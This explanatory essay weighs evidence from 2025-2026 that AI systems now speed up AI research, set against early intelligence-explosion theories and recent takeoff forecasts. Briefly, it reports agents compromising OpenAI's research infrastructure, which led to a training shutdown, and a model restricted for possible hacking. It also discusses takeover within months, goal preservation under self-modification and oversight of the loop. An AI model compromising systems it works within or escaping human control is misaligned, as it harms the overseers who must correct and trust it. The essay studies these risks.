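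Horvitz and Sheila McIlraith, both members of the 2009 panel, co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They and their co-authors consider the evidence for an explosion preliminary and mixed, but think the stakes are high enough to justify urgent preparation. They suggest that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how much of their research AI systems do and how fast those systems are improving, so that outsiders could tell whether an explosion had begun.

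## Whether AI systems that do AI research form the predicted loop

AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors, so the early writers' picture can be compared with a working example. The two differ in four respects:

| | Early picture | AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What improves | The machine's own program, or the design of the next machine | The code, data and methods that produce the next trained model |
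| Who closes the loop | One machine, with help from its programmers at first | A company's staff, models and chips |
| Length of a round | Days or less once the machine does the work | Months |
| Who chooses what to work on | The machine | Mostly people |

Bostrom's model can describe either arrangement, but Yudkowsky's seed AI fits only the early picture.

### Improving the training process

In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, which combines its Gemini language models with an evolutionary search. People supply a program and a test that scores it. The models propose changes, the system scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications on Google's chips, which made an important routine in Gemini's training 23 percent faster and cut total training time by 1 percent.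 A scheduling rule it found also recovers about 0.7 percent of the computing power in Google's data centres.

Gemini had therefore helped shorten its own training, but the feedback was weak. If every round cut the training time by another 1 percent, halving it would take 69 rounds. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve did not change the weights of its language models.

Anthropic gives each new model a similar task. The model receives code that trains a small AI and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, so these results do not mean that Anthropic can train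 its own models 52 times as fast. But they do show rapid progress at one kind of work the loop needs, where the goal is fixed and a computer can measure success.

### A company closes the loop

No model at these companies produces its successor alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, describes how people and agents share the company's work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had done less work in total than the staff. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at customer prices.

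OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system still needs supervision. Somebody had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments each than ever, but the company had also acquired many more chips, so the increase may not be entirely due to agents.

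People can still interrupt this loop. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it restricted work on its Astra model because the model might be able to hack. The computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the affected work fell by 59 percent over the following week, but researchers moved most of it to other models, and the total hardly changed. The episode supports Bostrom's point that people can withhold effort from a project, though slowing work on one model does not necessarily slow the company.

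The length of a round is harder to establish. Anthropic's best models in its tests were Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, which suggests an interval of five or six months. The actual delay may be shorter, because Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview in March, before its announcement. Some improvements, such as better tools for the agents, also feed back into the research sooner. But human code review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, so Anthropic added an automated reviewer.

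### Who chooses what to try

Anthropic wrote in June that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still had large gaps in its judgment about which goals to pursue. OpenAI reported that people still set its research priorities, and that high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what its agents wrote.

To measure one part of this judgment, Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred Opus 4.5's choice 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step had been strong,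 the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The models were improving but were not yet better than Anthropic's researchers overall.

In another experiment, agents running Claude investigated whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant that the strong model only matched the weak one, and 100 percent meant that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

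*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent without a scoring rule. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference but had not yet made public. One was about controlling the personality traits of language models, and the other about detecting when a model that works with tables receives unfamiliar data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a supply of chips for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

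The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the research was poor. Reviewers clearly rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original authors' first ideas, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up too soon. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later criticised, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's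 GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in much the same ways.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. But other evidence from the autumn supports the same conclusion. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent given a research area in a sentence or two chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated them favourable or borderline for a workshop, but too weak for a main conference and low in novelty.

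Anthropic replies that AI research rarely depends on brilliant new ideas. Most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which its models do well. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the leading companies' work is open-ended. If Anthropic is right, AI could take over most of the work without better judgment, but people would still limit the pace. For example, if choosing directions were 5 percent of the work and nothing made it faster, research could go at most 20 times as fast, even if AI did everything else instantly. That increase would still be enormous, but it would not keep growing unless AI also took over the last 5 percent.

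### Has progress become faster?

More code and more experiments strengthen the loop only if they lead to better models sooner. The best attempt to measure this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. For the new assessment, METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including the test scores of unreleased models. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

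Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of it. By that guess, AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate, since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

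These figures are uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Most of the tests also had clear right answers, so the results may not apply to messier work. METR thought causes other than AI had probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025.

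Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help competitors. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic described the speedup from AI as "not yet" a factor of two in its public August risk report, but called a higher factor plausible in the private version. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company reaches when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded in *AI is dramatically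 accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In November, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" it. The central estimate is 1.9, and the range is wide enough that either Cotra or Anthropic could be right.

Doubling the pace of progress probably requires more than twice as much research. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that AI assistance speeds up only the research and does not by itself provide more chips or data. In Jones's equation, if λ is 0.6, making progress 1.7 times as fast takes about 2.4 times as much research labour. That is less than the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported, which Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, judges very unlikely if it means that everyone there in effect does four hours' work in one. But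 it is well above what many people expected. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

The best-known sceptical case, Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), appeared six weeks before METR's assessment. Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, agreed that AI was already helping to improve itself, but calculated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argued that real research is harder than benchmarks, that ideas get harder to find and that each step forward takes exponentially more resources. He also saw no sign of acceleration.

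METR's finding is evidence against the last of these points, but it does not refute his calculation. AI may have become useful enough to speed up research largely because companies kept buying chips and hiring people. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, but computing power was still growing, so nobody has observed what would happen if it stopped. The September estimate by Cunningham and colleagues also put the loop below the threshold, at 9 percent per point on the index instead of the required 15. Using METR's lower survey figures of 2 to 4 percent, the loop would have to be roughly four to eight times stronger to reach the threshold, which is close to Naam's range.

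One year of faster progress cannot show whether the pace will keep rising. If the pace stays at 1.9 times the old rate, the first three years will bring as much progress as 5.7 years at the old rate. If it starts at 1.9 times and doubles every year, they will bring 13.3 years' worth. The two cases are identical for the first year, and METR's data cover only about that long. Naam accepts that he could be wrong and that everyone needs better data.

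The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, suggests in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that safety discussions may be wrong to centre on such an event. AI could also become dangerous through steady progress, though people would then have more time to respond.

### Where is the "self"?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" refers to. He notes that recent models have improved largely through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, especially coding and mathematics. Progress on those tasks does not show that a model can do everything else its own improvement requires, and somebody or something has to judge that other work. He compares a closed system that learns only from itself to a microphone placed next to its own loudspeaker, which soon produces nothing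 but noise.

In 1999, the "self" in self-improvement was a program with access to its own code. In 2026, it is better described as the company. Its models write code and run experiments, its staff choose among the results, and both use the next model. This arrangement is open to new data, experimental results and people's judgments, so the comparison with a microphone does not fit it well. The objection based on that comparison would become stronger if companies removed the people before they had a reliable substitute for their judgment.

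The study by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that such a substitute is partly available. Each agent could send its paper to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished text. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and neither did the human experts. An outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents relied on it too heavily. A company could use the stricter kind of review to train better research agents. But both papers were bad, so the experiment could not show whether the strict reviewer would have recognised a good one.

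Good's argument requires only that each machine can design a better one, so it would work equally well if the machines were separate or had human colleagues. Whether a machine rewrites itself or a separate successor is built matters more for safety. Yudkowsky and Omohundro expected a machine to preserve its own goals when it rewrote itself. When a company trains a new model, its staff can try to change those goals, although they may fail or not notice what they have changed.

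### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's assessment led several forecasters to expect a much faster takeoff. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, whose 2025 scenario "AI 2027" has AI take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They define this as when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

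They calculate that a 1.7-fold speedup from AI puts the world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In February, however, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they raised this to 75 percent in July. That comparison covered many predictions, whereas the five-month figure covers only AI's contribution to research. The new forecasts rest mainly on METR's estimate, so they should not count as separate evidence for it. If the true acceleration were 1.4 and AI caused 80 percent of it, the speedup from AI would be only about 1.3.

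Other experts are less certain. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate Patel hosted in late November, Kokotajlo gave a more than 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil gave it around 20 percent, and his median date for full automation was 2040. They agreed that even a 20 percent chance was high enough to require a serious plan.

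Christiano, who argued in 2018 for a gradual takeoff, has become much more worried. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. This is consistent with his earlier argument that progress could be smooth and still become very fast.

### Early claims and present evidence

Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all claimed that AI can help to build better AI and that this can speed up progress, and this basic claim now has direct support. Several of the advantages Yudkowsky expected machines to have are also visible. OpenAI can run more agents by using more chips, without training more people. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude took about two hours, instead of the usual two or three days, to find the cause of a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs.

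AI systems started to speed up AI research while they were still poor at choosing hypotheses and recognising dead ends. Good's argument instead began with a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity. The actual order fits Christiano's expectation that AI would be mediocre at self-improvement before it was great at it, and Yudkowsky's view in 2008 that programmers would do most of the early work.

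The evidence is strongest against the idea that an AI must understand its own program to improve itself. Claude has contributed to better versions of Claude without being able to read its own weights. The work also takes large companies, chip factories run by other firms, and enormous computing power, whereas in 2001 Yudkowsky thought his small team could build a seed AI on a cluster of ordinary machines.

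Bostrom's crossover may be close. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 and AI contributes about 0.7 of it, AI's share is 38 percent. At the top of METR's range, 2.9, the same reasoning gives 52 percent, just over half. These shares are crude because people and AI systems work together, and neither would achieve its share alone. METR's 80 percent guess could also be wrong.

Yudkowsky's prediction that a self-improving AI would stall or explode is harder to judge. AI research has so far done neither. It has sped up, but people can still follow it. However, he expected the fastest phase only once an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers, and present systems do not clearly meet that condition. They therefore cannot show how the length of each round or the size of each improvement would change if people no longer chose the goals. They also cannot show whether an AI's good behaviour would survive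 a much larger rise in its abilities.

No one has observed a sudden rise inside one machine, either. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump when Mythos appeared, with progress otherwise at its usual rate. When METR added the unreleased models, the scores looked more like a general acceleration. Even a real jump between two models would not be the event Yudkowsky described, because people spent months training the second one. A clear test would need AIs that choose the research directions and build their successors with little human help. If such AIs made years of progress in a week, that would be strong evidence for a takeoff within hours or days, whereas taking months for each ordinary improvement would be strong evidence against it. The public might not learn of such rapid progress in time, since the first signs would probably appear in unreleased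 models.
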